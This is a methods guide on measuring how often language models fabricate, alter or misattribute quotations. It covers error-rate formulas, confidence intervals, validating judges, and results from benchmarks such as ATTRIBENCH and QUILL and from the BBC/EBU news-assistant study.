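Suppose a tester gives a model 500 prompts, each asking for one quotation. The model abstains on 120 and gives 380 quotations, of which 210 are correct, 57 altered, 38 misattributed and 75 not found. An *attempt* is a prompt the model answers with a quotation.

| Measure | Formula | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | abstentions / prompts | 120/500 = 24.0% |
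| Alteration rate | altered / attempts | 57/380 = 15.0% |
| Misattribution rate | misattributed / attempts | 38/380 = 10.0% |
| Fabrication rate | fabricated / attempts | at most 75/380 = 19.7% |
| Error rate among attempts | all false quotations / attempts | 170/380 = 44.7% |
| Error rate over all prompts | all false quotations / prompts | 170/500 = 34.0% |

The fabrication rate is "at most" 19.7% because some of the quotations that were not found may be genuine. The two error rates are also upper bounds, since they count all 75 unfound quotations as false. If all 75 were genuine, only the 95 altered and misattributed quotations would be false, and the rates would be 25.0% and 19.0%. In Naser's audit, a second check of 75 references that the matching program had classed as invented found that eight were real. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*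 (2026) defines a fabricated reference as one that could not be verified in four indexes or by manual review, and acknowledges that some of these references may exist.

Some quotations are both altered and misattributed. Recording the wording and the speaker in separate columns shows both errors, but the quotation still counts only once in the total. IslamicEval 2026's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* describes a similar approach in the second edition of the competition on religious quotations, which scores the quoted text and the claimed source as separate fragments.

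When an answer contains several quotations, the number of attempts no longer equals the number of quotations. The tester should then divide the number of false quotations by the total number of quotations, and separately report the share of prompts whose answer contains at least one false quotation.

Suppression should also be counted separately. Berman and colleagues measure it in two ways. When the prompt has no supporting documents, they count answers that name nobody. When the prompt includes the author's name among retrieved examples, they count every answer that fails to give the correct name. The second count includes answers with a wrong name, so adding it to the misattribution count would count some answers twice.

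### How abstentions can reverse a ranking

Let Model A be the model in the constructed example, and suppose that Model B answers the same prompts but rarely abstains.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 120 | 10 |
| Quotations given | 380 | 490 |
| False quotations | 170 | 196 |
| Error rate among attempts | 44.7% | 40.0% |
| Error rate over all prompts | 34.0% | 39.2% |
| Correct quotations over all prompts | 42.0% | 58.8% |

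Model B is more reliable when it gives a quotation, but Model A produces fewer false quotations in total because it answers less often. A reader looking at a quotation needs the error rate among the quotations given, while a company estimating how many false quotations its users will receive needs the error rate over all prompts. Neither rate is enough alone. For example, a model that always abstains has an error rate of zero over all prompts but is useless.

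When an answer can hold several quotations, the total number of false ones depends on how many quotations the model puts in each answer and how often it abstains. Naser found that the same prompts produced 8,952 references from Llama 4 Scout but only 3,293 from GPT-5-nano, which listed fewer in each response. Models may also abstain on different questions, so one can look more accurate by skipping the hard ones. Comparing two models on the prompts that both attempted helps to check for this. Combining errors and abstentions into a single score requires deciding how heavily to penalise wrong answers, so the separate rates should always appear beside the combined score.

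### Confidence intervals and sample size

The 500 prompts are a sample of all the prompts that the tester could have used, and another 500 would give somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For a proportion p from n quotations, the *Wilson interval* is:

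[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the 75 quotations not found out of 380, p is 0.197 and the Wilson interval runs from about 16% to 24%. A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but is unreliable when errors are rare. If a tester finds no errors in 30 quotations, the simpler formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval extends to about 11%. Neither formula accounts for uncertainty about whether the unfound quotations are genuine, which requires the separate lower and upper bounds.

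To compare two models, the tester should choose the sample size in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the necessary calculation. Suppose the true error rates are 12% and 8%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally accurate. For two independent samples, the number of quotations per model is:

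n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 880

These figures are numbers of quotations, not prompts. Model A abstains on 24% of prompts, so about 1,160 prompts are needed to get 880 quotations from it.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question before averaging. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, about 450 shared prompts would be enough, provided both models attempted all of them. The correlation could be much lower, so a small pilot test should come first.

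### When 380 quotations are worth fewer

These formulas assume that every quotation provides independent information, which is rarely true because quotations from the same speaker form a *cluster*. A model that has learned one of Churchill's speeches well will probably quote several lines of it correctly, and a model that has learned little about an obscure minister may fail on every question about that person.

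If each cluster has m quotations and their errors have an average correlation of r, a sample of n quotations gives about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. If the 380 quotations come from 38 speakers, ten each, with a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to 380/2.8, or about 136. The interval for the not-found share widens from 16–24% to about 14–27%, and reliably distinguishing a rate of 12% from one of 8% would take nearly 2,500 quotations per model instead of 880. Testing more speakers with fewer quotations each is better. Berman and colleagues did this in one of their two datasets, which has 7,964 quotations from 2,968 authors and no more than ten from anyone.

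The adjustment can be large. On a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one. Near-duplicate quotations create the same problem. Niculae and colleagues collected 267,737 distinct quotations from Obama's speeches, but grouping overlapping versions of the same passage left only 53,504 groups. If a test includes several versions of the same line, they belong in one cluster.

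Collecting several answers to each prompt gives a better estimate of how a model handles that prompt, but 500 prompts with three answers each are not 1,500 independent prompts. The tester should average the results for each prompt and calculate the interval from the 500 averages. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, two answers per prompt reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, since this changes the model's behaviour and can make the estimate less precise.

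The variation between runs can be larger than the gap between two models. When Zhang and colleagues ran their whole test three times, verbatim quotations fully supported 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7% of GPT-5.4-mini's claims, and 66.8%, 63.4% and 64.9% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's. Gemini was ahead in the first run and behind in the other two. For the statistics, testers can use the Python library *evalci* (2026), which handles clusters, repeated answers and paired comparisons.

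### Checking the judges

As with the archive searches, two people should judge the difficult cases independently and blind. Their raw agreement can be misleading when most quotations are correct. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges agree on 90 of 100 quotations and each marks 80 as acceptable. They would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A low value usually means the judges need clearer instructions, for example on whether a corrected verb tense counts as an alteration.

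Many testers now use a language model as a judge. Zhang and colleagues used one to decide whether quotations supported a claim, then compared its judgments with those of two people on 70 cases. Kappa was 0.85 between the two people, and 0.86 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. Agreement was good, but the sample was small and both people were study authors. Berman and colleagues used a weaker check for their name-matching program. They reported 99% accuracy on 1,000 answers, but another language model made the comparison, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the program.

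A model should not replace the string search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models detect when a legal citation points to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 detected only 55.5% of these errors. In 92% of the errors it missed in examples with verbatim quotations, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the cited page, which an ordinary text search would have found immediately. Even specialised systems make many mistakes. The best entry in Mubarak and colleagues' competition judged 89.8% of religious quotations correctly, while labelling every quotation correct would have scored 70%. Those teams also had a fixed collection of texts to search, which nobody has for politicians.

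To validate a judge, the tester needs quotations that people have already labelled. *Sensitivity* is the share of false quotations that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable ones that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use these figures to correct the judge's results. Applied to false quotations, their formula is:

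corrected error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 18% of 400 quotations. The corrected rate is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70, or 11.4%. The raw rate is too high because most quotations are acceptable and the judge wrongly flags a tenth of those.

The correction adds uncertainty because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If they were estimated from 100 false and 100 acceptable quotations, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval from about 1% to 20%. Testing more model output would barely narrow it. The tester would need more human labels, especially of acceptable quotations, because most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the specificity estimate.

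A judge that works well on one model's answers may work badly on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and random guessing gives 0. On biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler found that using the same correction for two models can produce a confident result that ranks the worse model higher. Testers should label a sample from every model they compare and publish J for each one. If J is close to 0 for any model, the correction becomes unstable, and people will have to score that model's quotations themselves.

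## Testing what a model recalls without sources

Before testing a model's memory, the tester has to make sure the model cannot search the web, because many chat applications search without telling the user. Sending the prompts through the developer's API with search switched off is safer.

Testers can use three kinds of prompt, which expose different errors.

| Test | Sample prompt | Good answer |
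|---|---|---|
| Name the speaker | Who said of the US tariffs on Canada, "this is a very dumb thing to do"? If you don't know, say so. | Justin Trudeau, or an abstention |
| Supply a quotation | Quote one sentence, word for word, from Justin Trudeau's address on US tariffs of 4 March 2025. If you can't recall one exactly, say so. | A sentence from the transcript, or an abstention |
| Reject a false speaker | What was Mark Twain's point when he coined the phrase "lies, damned lies, and statistics"? | Twain did not coin it |

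When the test asks who said a quotation, a program can score the answer by searching it for the right name. But the tester supplies the words, so this test can detect misattributed quotations but not fabricated or altered ones. The quotation also has to be distinctive. Many people must have said "this is a very dumb thing to do", so the sample prompt mentions the tariffs. Even a correct name doesn't prove that the model remembers the quotation, since the subject or style may reveal who the speaker is. To estimate how much guessing helps, the tester can add quotations from speeches given after the model's training data ends. The model can't have memorised those, so any correct names are guesses.

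Asking for a quotation is the only one of these tests that detects fabricated and altered quotations, and it resembles what people ask for in practice. It takes more work, because each answer needs its own search of the record. The check is much easier when the prompt names one recorded speech, because the evaluator can compare the answer with a complete transcript. With an open request, such as "Give me a quotation by Einstein", the model chooses the line and may repeat the few it has learned best. A good score is then weak evidence of how well the model recalls the rest of what Einstein said.

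The false-speaker test measures whether a model corrects a mistake in the question. A model that objected to every question would get a perfect score, so the tester should also ask the same questions with the true speakers. If a model objects to 60 of 100 false attributions but also to 20 of 100 true ones, the false alarms make its 60% score much less impressive. When the model accepts a false speaker, the tester can ask in a separate conversation who said the words. If the model names the right person there, it had the knowledge but deferred to the user in the first conversation.

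### Passages from famous books

Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, cut the ten most downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into 400-word passages and asked three open models who wrote each one. They then checked a random 162 answers per book by hand (67 for Henrik Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, which is short). The table gives the average counts per book and the error rate calculated from them.

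| Model | Right author | Wrong author | Unknown | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 110 | 40 | 2 | 27% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 64 | 42 | 46 | 40% |
| Gemma-7B | 47 | 48 | 57 | 51% |

The three models gave similar numbers of wrong names. Mixtral gave far more correct names, partly because it almost always gave a name, while the other two often gave none. The "unknown" label includes blank replies and off-topic answers.

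Adewumi and colleagues also propose a score called the Simple Hallucination Index. With o wrong names, u unknowns and c correct names in t answers, it is:

SHI = o/(o + u) × (1 − c/t)

Every answer falls into one of these groups, so o + u equals t − c, and the formula reduces to o/t. The index is therefore the share of all prompts answered with a wrong name, and it does not penalize abstaining. On Tobias Smollett's *Ferdinand Count Fathom*, Gemma never named the right author, but its index was only 0.25 because it mostly gave no name. Mixtral was right 23 times but had a much worse index of 0.83. Adewumi and colleagues report a near-perfect negative correlation between the index and accuracy for Mixtral. This is not evidence that the index works, because a model that almost never abstains must have a wrong-name rate close to one minus its accuracy.

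Mixtral named the right author for every sampled passage of Jane Austen and Charles Dickens. For three novels by Smollett, it was right for 10% to 29% of passages and usually named someone else. All three had about twice as many downloads as Dickens's *Great Expectations*, so downloads are a poor guide to what a model has learned. Adewumi and colleagues do not explain the failure. One possible explanation is that far more people have written about Dickens than about Smollett.

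Long passages also contain clues, such as characters' names. LLaMA-2 correctly attributed one passage to Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* and mentioned the character Svidrigaïlov, but it placed the passage in a chapter called "The Pro and the Contra". That novel has no such chapter, though a part of *The Brothers Karamazov* has nearly that title. The answer still counted as correct because the test checked only the author's surname.

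### Short quotations: ATTRIBENCH

Mixtral 8x7B did far worse on short quotations, naming the right author less than 10% of the time on ATTRIBENCH, a benchmark that Berman and colleagues published in April 2026.

ATTRIBENCH draws on JSTET, a corpus of about 500,000 quotations that other researchers assembled for matching quotations to images. Berman and colleagues kept quotations of 5 to 30 words from individual people and deleted any author's name from the text. The first of their two sets has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The second has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 authors, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

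The groups are also matched for fame, measured by the number of Google results for each author's name. Models recall famous authors better, and White men in the original corpus had about three times as many results as Black women. The matching program took an author from the smallest group, found authors with similar counts in the other three, and took the same number of quotations from each. After matching, the groups' average counts were almost identical.

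The direct prompt was "Please identify the author of the following quote", with an instruction to answer in one sentence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the 11 models, naming the right author about 25–27% of the time on the first set and 21–23% on the second. Kimi-K2.5 reached 22.5% and 18.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick, Mixtral and two Qwen models scored under 10% on both sets, and GPT-OSS-120B under 2%.

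A low score could simply mean that a model often admits that it doesn't know. The rates at which models gave no name show otherwise. Averaging them over the four groups, which are equal in size, gives these results for the direct prompt on the first set:

| Model | Right author | Wrong author | No author | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.7% | 60.3% | 13.0% | 69% |
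| Kimi-K2.5 | 22.5% | 66.5% | 11.0% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.7% | 72.8% | 25.5% | 98% |

On the second set, the error rates among attempts were 73%, 79% and 97%, so GPT-5.1 was wrong more than two-thirds of the time when it named an author.

These error rates are probably higher than most users would see. Search was off, and reasoning (working through a problem before answering) was also off except in GPT-OSS-120B, which used its lowest reasoning setting. The prompt didn't offer "I don't know" as an answer. Many of the authors are also fairly obscure. The typical author in the first set had about 107,000 search results, and the minimum was 1,000. Accuracy would probably be higher on quotations from Churchill, Einstein and Obama.

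The answer key comes from a scraped corpus, not from primary sources. Berman and colleagues checked 200 of the attributions by hand and found two errors (1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 3.6%), so bad labels can't explain model error rates near 70%. But the researchers don't say what they accepted as proof of an attribution.

ATTRIBENCH excludes every quotation that its source corpus lists under more than one name. This makes the answer key less ambiguous, but it removes many of the contested sayings that models might be most likely to misattribute. The benchmark therefore measures how well models recall attributions that few people dispute, and it provides little evidence about whether they repeat well-known misattributions.

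Nobody seems to have published ATTRIBENCH results for newer models, but the code and data are public, so a tester can run the benchmark on a current model. The most informative test would be to run it once with the original settings, for comparison, and again with reasoning turned on and the model allowed to abstain.

### Fame, race and sex

Accuracy rose with the author's fame in every model, and the relationship was strongest in the best models. An average score therefore partly reflects which authors the tester chose, so testers should also publish accuracy by level of fame.

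Search results are a rough measure of fame, because a little-known author may share a name with a celebrity. Berman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each name appears in Dolma, a large public collection of text for training language models. The two measures agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.85 for the first set and 0.77 for the second.

Matching for fame did not remove the gaps between groups. On the first set, at least 10 of the 11 models were most accurate for White men. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for every other group. Accuracy was lowest for Black women. On the second set, the same two models were about ten points more accurate for White authors than for Black authors. Nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for either Latino or Asian authors.

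With nearly 2,000 quotations per group, a gap of ten points is too large to be chance, even allowing for several quotations from the same author. The cause is less clear. Berman and colleagues tested whether White men's quotations appear online with their names more often than other groups' do. For 3,188 quotations, they counted the pages that contained both the exact quotation and the author's name. The counts were similar across groups, and slightly higher for Black women than for White men, so this explanation is unlikely for the first set. They did not run the check on the second set, where the gaps for Latino and Asian authors are large.

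The race labels are another weak point. For 2% to 28% of authors, depending on the group, the label came from Wikidata, a public database. For the rest, Berman and colleagues used a label only when two language models agreed on it. They checked 200 authors and found two with the wrong race or sex, so mislabelling probably has little effect on the gaps.

### When the model leaves the name out

Berman and colleagues measured suppression with an indirect prompt: "Briefly summarize the context in which the following quote was written." When the prompt contains only the quotation, they call the share of answers that name no author *omission suppression*. When the prompt also supplies the author's name, they call the share of answers that leave the name out *evidence-conditioned suppression*.

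For the second measure, the prompt also included five quotations, each with its author's name. One was always the quotation in question, marked as a perfect match, and the other four were similar quotations from the same dataset. The model therefore only had to copy a name from the prompt. The table shows the results for two of the four groups in the first set.

| Model | No author, name not supplied: White men | Black women | Correct author missing, name supplied: White men | Black women |
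|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1% | 63.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.8% | 40.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| GLM-5 | 27.6% | 43.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.1% | 42.1% | 15.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 81.5% | 15.3% | 26.4% |

Across all 11 models, omission suppression was about 15 points lower for White men than for Black women, and about 10 points lower than for White women or Black men. In the second set, it was about 10 points lower for White authors than for Latino and Asian authors, and 8 points lower than for Black authors.

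Supplying the name shrank the gaps and in some models removed them. GPT-5.1 left out the right name about equally often for all four groups in the first set. Large gaps remained elsewhere, with GPT-OSS-120B failing to give the right name for 32% of Latino authors and 16% of White authors. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from a sample of 1,200 quotations from each set, because the longer prompts were expensive to run.

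Berman and colleagues don't claim that a model should always name the author when nobody has asked, and leaving out a name may be better than giving a wrong one. If models had mainly been leaving out doubtful guesses, the names they did give should have been more accurate with the indirect prompt than with the direct one. The published rates show no such improvement for GPT-5.1 or Kimi-K2.5. With the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1 gave the right name in 13.0% of answers and no name in 57.8%, so it gave a wrong name in 29.2%. Of the names it gave, 69% were wrong, the same as with the direct prompt. For Kimi-K2.5, the figure was 75% with both prompts.

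The indirect prompt also changed the ranking. GPT-5.1 beat Kimi-K2.5 when the prompt asked for the author, but Kimi gave the right name more often with the indirect prompt (16.4% vs. 13.0%). The direct prompt is better for testing what a model has learned. The indirect one is closer to what happens when someone asks about a quotation for another reason, though its one-sentence limit may have led models to omit names.

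Suppression is easy to reduce when the model is given the author's name. Accuracy was then nearly perfect with the direct prompt. Berman and colleagues also added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the indirect prompt. With this addition, all 11 models came close to perfect accuracy for every group when given the name. Without the name, accuracy was between the results for the direct and original indirect prompts, and the gaps between groups remained.

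### Asking the model for a quotation: QUILL

ATTRIBENCH can't detect invented wording, because the tester supplies the words. *QUILL* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for quotations that models produce themselves. The model has to fill a gap in a paragraph with a suitable quotation from a famous person. The test set has 600 paragraphs in English and Chinese, on subjects such as law, diplomacy, technology and daily life. Most seem to be in Chinese, since 204 of the 275 examples that Xiao and colleagues analysed by hand were Chinese.

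Two of QUILL's five scores concern truth. *Authenticity* is 1 if the quotation is real and 0 if it isn't. The checker first looks for the quotation in QUILL's own database. If it isn't there, the checker searches Google Scholar and Baidu Scholar, and GPT-4o extracts the author and source from the results. A person steps in when the search engines disagree. *Credibility* is 1 if the quotation fits the author or source that the paragraph names. The other three scores measure how well the quotation suits the paragraph, how smoothly the result reads and how unusual the quotation is.

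| Model | Authenticity | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| QUILL's retrieval system | 1.00 | 1.00 |

About a fifth of GPT-4o's quotations and more than half of Llama-2-13B's failed the authenticity check. Larger models in the same family did better. In Qwen1.5, for example, authenticity rose with model size, from 0.63 to 0.66 to 0.72.

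The credibility scores are much lower. If both scores cover the same paragraphs, at least 56% of GPT-4o's quotations were real but did not fit the author or source in the paragraph. Xiao and colleagues call GPT-4o the best model on credibility in their text, but DeepSeek-R1 has a higher score in their table. DeepSeek-R1 came out after QUILL's first version, so they probably added it to the table later without updating the text.

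Some of these failures may come from the prompt, which tells the model to output a quotation and "NO MORE INFORMATION". A model that can't recall a suitable line has to break the instructions or invent one. QUILL therefore doesn't measure how often a model would fabricate a quotation if it were free to decline. Asking the models to think step by step had mixed effects, raising Qwen1.5-72B's authenticity from 0.72 to 0.78 but lowering Llama-2-13B's from 0.48 to 0.45.

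QUILL's retrieval system finds quotations in the database that resemble the paragraph in meaning, then reranks them, favouring those that make the surrounding text more predictable to a language model and that appear less often on the web. The system adds the top quotation and its author or source to the prompt, and the model works the quotation into the paragraph. The most suitable candidate came first in 49% of cases with this reranking, compared with 43% when GPT-4o did the ranking and 13% without reranking.

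The perfect scores for authenticity and credibility are much less impressive, because the system takes its quotations from the same database that the checker uses as proof, so they are almost certain to pass. The ranking formula doesn't check a quotation's author either. Xiao and colleagues attribute both perfect scores to the use of the database, but the scores show only that the system copied the database's entries faithfully.

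Those entries are of doubtful quality. The database contains 32,022 quotations, of which 16,393 are English. Xiao and colleagues took the English ones from BrainyQuote, AZQuotes and Goodreads, which are all wholly or partly quote aggregators. Three annotators used search engines to check 100 random quotations from each of the database's three sections, and passed 99 of the English ones. Since such searches often lead back to the same websites or to copies of them, the 99% mostly shows that the quotations match other copies online.

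QUILL's authenticity score is best read as the share of quotations that other people also circulate. It can catch invented quotations, but it will count a popular misquotation as authentic. A more reliable version would keep QUILL's task, let the model abstain, and check each quotation against primary sources. No direct successor seems to have done this.

### Popular misquotations and false speakers

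*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, a few of which concern misquotations and misattributions. The questions target *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers that a model learns because people often write them, such as a famous saying credited to the wrong person.

The best model, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. These figures cover the whole benchmark, and the paper gives no separate number for quotations. It breaks down results by category only in a chart, and only for GPT-3. A separate score for quotations would be imprecise anyway, because the categories average fewer than 22 questions. A model that got half of 21 questions right would have a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 70%.

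*TruthfulQA* is more useful for its methods. It counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether each answer was informative. In a test reported in the appendix, one prompt told GPT-3 to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Compared with the standard prompt, it raised the share of truthful answers from 20% to 58%, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. Most of the additional truthful answers were therefore uninformative.

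Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to make a control question that didn't involve the misconception. GPT-3 said that fortune cookies came from China, which the researchers counted as false, but it gave the right origin for chocolate chip cookies. The largest models did well on the controls, so the form of the questions was not the main problem. A quotation test could likewise pair a saying that people wrongly credit to Twain with a comparable line from one of his books. If a model attributes only the genuine line correctly, it has probably learned the popular error.

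The GPT-3 results are dated. The questions have been public since 2021, and newer models may have trained on them, so a high score today could partly reflect memorised answers. A tester who wants to include popular misquotations should write new questions and keep them private.

No large published test seems to give a model real quotations with false speakers and count its objections. The nearest method comes from research on fiction. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3 8B a novel's title and author, a passage and a line of dialogue, and asked who was speaking. They had replaced the speaker's name in the passage with one that doesn't occur in the book. The model was relying on the passage if it answered with the replacement name, and on memory if it answered with the original.

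To adapt this swap to politicians, a tester could put one senator's genuine words in a short invented news item under another senator's name, then ask the model who really said them. A model that gives the original senator's name has recalled the quotation rather than relying on the name in the item. The items should be used only in the test, because anywhere else they would be false quotations.

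### Politicians and scientists

None of these memory tests reports a separate score for politicians or scientists. ATTRIBENCH divides its authors by race and sex, QUILL divides its paragraphs by subject, and the book passages come from novelists and a playwright. No published benchmark therefore supports a claim about how often a particular model misquotes politicians from memory.

Several related studies measure how well models identify speakers or sources in a text they are given. Given the text and a list of characters, Llama-3 8B identified the speakers of about 90% of quotations in 22 novels. It scored 98% on a novel published after its training data ends, so it was evidently reading and not remembering. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) reports 94.5% on English novels for a specialised system that also reads the text. In a Santa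 Clara University benchmark, models extracting sources from news articles get the type, name and title of a source right 80–93% of the time. These high scores don't contradict ATTRIBENCH's low ones, because finding a name in a text is much easier than recalling it.

*ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) compares how politicians' real speeches and ChatGPT's imitations use presuppositions, which are claims presented as already accepted. The imitations are openly artificial, so the study has no bearing on whether ChatGPT's quotations are genuine.

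Reusing ATTRIBENCH would be the easiest way to get a first estimate. Its data are public, and Wikidata lists many people's occupations, so a tester could pick out the politicians and scientists and score them separately. The tester would need to match the two groups for fame, as Berman and colleagues matched theirs. Otherwise, a difference in their scores might only mean that the politicians were better known.

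A new test could use better sources and include contested sayings. If the true error rate among attempts is near 70%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 320 independent attempts per profession. If the test uses three quotations from each person, and errors on the same person's quotations have a correlation of 0.2, each profession needs about 450 attempts, which means 150 politicians and 150 scientists. If the model abstains as often as GPT-5.1 did, getting that many attempts takes about 520 prompts per profession.

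## Testing quotations in answers drawn from news sources

When an assistant searches the web before answering, its quotations usually come with links, and a tester can compare them with the linked pages. This is much quicker than searching archives, but it only measures whether the assistant copied its sources faithfully, so an assistant that accurately copies a newspaper's misquotation will pass. The tester should also check some of the passes against recordings or transcripts to see whether the person said the words.

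### Checking an answer against its links

1. Ask the question in a new conversation, and record the date, the product version and the settings.
2. Save the answer and its links, noting which link belongs to which sentence.
3. List every quoted phrase, however short, with the speaker the answer names.
4. Open each link and save a copy of the page, because news sites update their articles.
5. Search the page for the words. If they are missing, try the answer's other links and then the wider web.
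6. Check who says the words on the page.

| On the linked page | Elsewhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, same speaker | No search needed | Faithful to the source |
| Similar words, same speaker | No exact match | Altered quotation |
| Same words, different speaker | Nothing to support the answer's speaker | Misattributed quotation |
| Nothing | Same words, same speaker | Genuine quotation, wrong link |
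| Nothing | Nothing | Not found, possibly fabricated |

A genuine quotation with the wrong link is a sourcing error, but a tester who checks only the linked page will mistake it for a fabrication. The BBC found an example in December 2024, when Perplexity quoted a police source on the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley. The quotation was not in the article Perplexity cited, but it was in another BBC article.

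A program can extract the quotations, open most of the links, search the pages for the quoted words and flag dead pages. Paywalls and videos often prevent this check, and so can the links themselves. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that Google's Gemini models returned redirect addresses through the API, so the researchers' software couldn't identify the sources, although a person could reach them by clicking the links.

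A journalist has to judge whether a change of wording would mislead readers, whom a pronoun in an article refers to, and whether the source is serious. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news. It also changed the tense of the sentence, added "non, non" at the end, and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of this. A program would have found only that the words were missing from the linked page. Recognising the satire and comparing the quotation with the programme's transcript required someone who knew the broadcaster's output.

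Judges are likely to agree more on whether a quotation's wording was changed than on how much the change matters. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts rated chatbots' answers to political questions. Their chance-adjusted agreement was 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited but only 0.39 on whether a claim was true, mostly because some applied the standard more strictly than others. Judges deciding whether an altered quotation is a "significant" error face a similar problem.

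### The BBC/EBU study

The joint BBC and EBU study, published in October 2025, is the largest test of this kind to report a separate result for quotations. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. At the time, ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used 2.5 Flash.

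The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" The organisers chose questions on subjects that many of the broadcasters had covered, and did not try to make the questions difficult. Each prompt began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block the assistants from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. The assistants therefore had better access to the broadcasters' articles than usual.

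In total, 271 journalists evaluated 2,709 answers to the core questions without knowing which assistant had written them. If an answer contained a direct quotation, the journalist judged whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. A problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. The percentages below come from the counts in the EBU report's appendix.

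| Assistant | Answers with a direct quotation | Significant problem | Some problem | No problem | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 10.7% | 24.8% | 60.3% | 4.2% |
| Copilot | 190 | 4.2% | 22.6% | 70.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20.3% | 35.5% | 34.1% | 10.0% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 10.6% | 25.7% | 61.7% | 1.9% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12.2% | 27.6% | 55.4% | 4.8% |

Journalists found significant problems in 12% of answers, the widely quoted figure, and lesser problems in another 28%. Many of the answers with lesser problems probably contain false quotations too, since a quotation with even one word changed counts as altered. The true share of answers with a false quotation is probably between 12% and 40%. These limits are approximate because the journalists may have missed some errors and marked down some genuine quotations for having the wrong link.

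Bad or missing links may explain part of Gemini's poor result. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of all its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants, and it often gave no direct link. The judges compared each quotation with its cited source, so a genuine quotation could fail because the answer didn't cite a proper source. Gemini also had by far the most "don't know" ratings.

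In 87 of the 128 answers with a significant quotation problem, the judge recorded that the problem involved the broadcaster's own news content.

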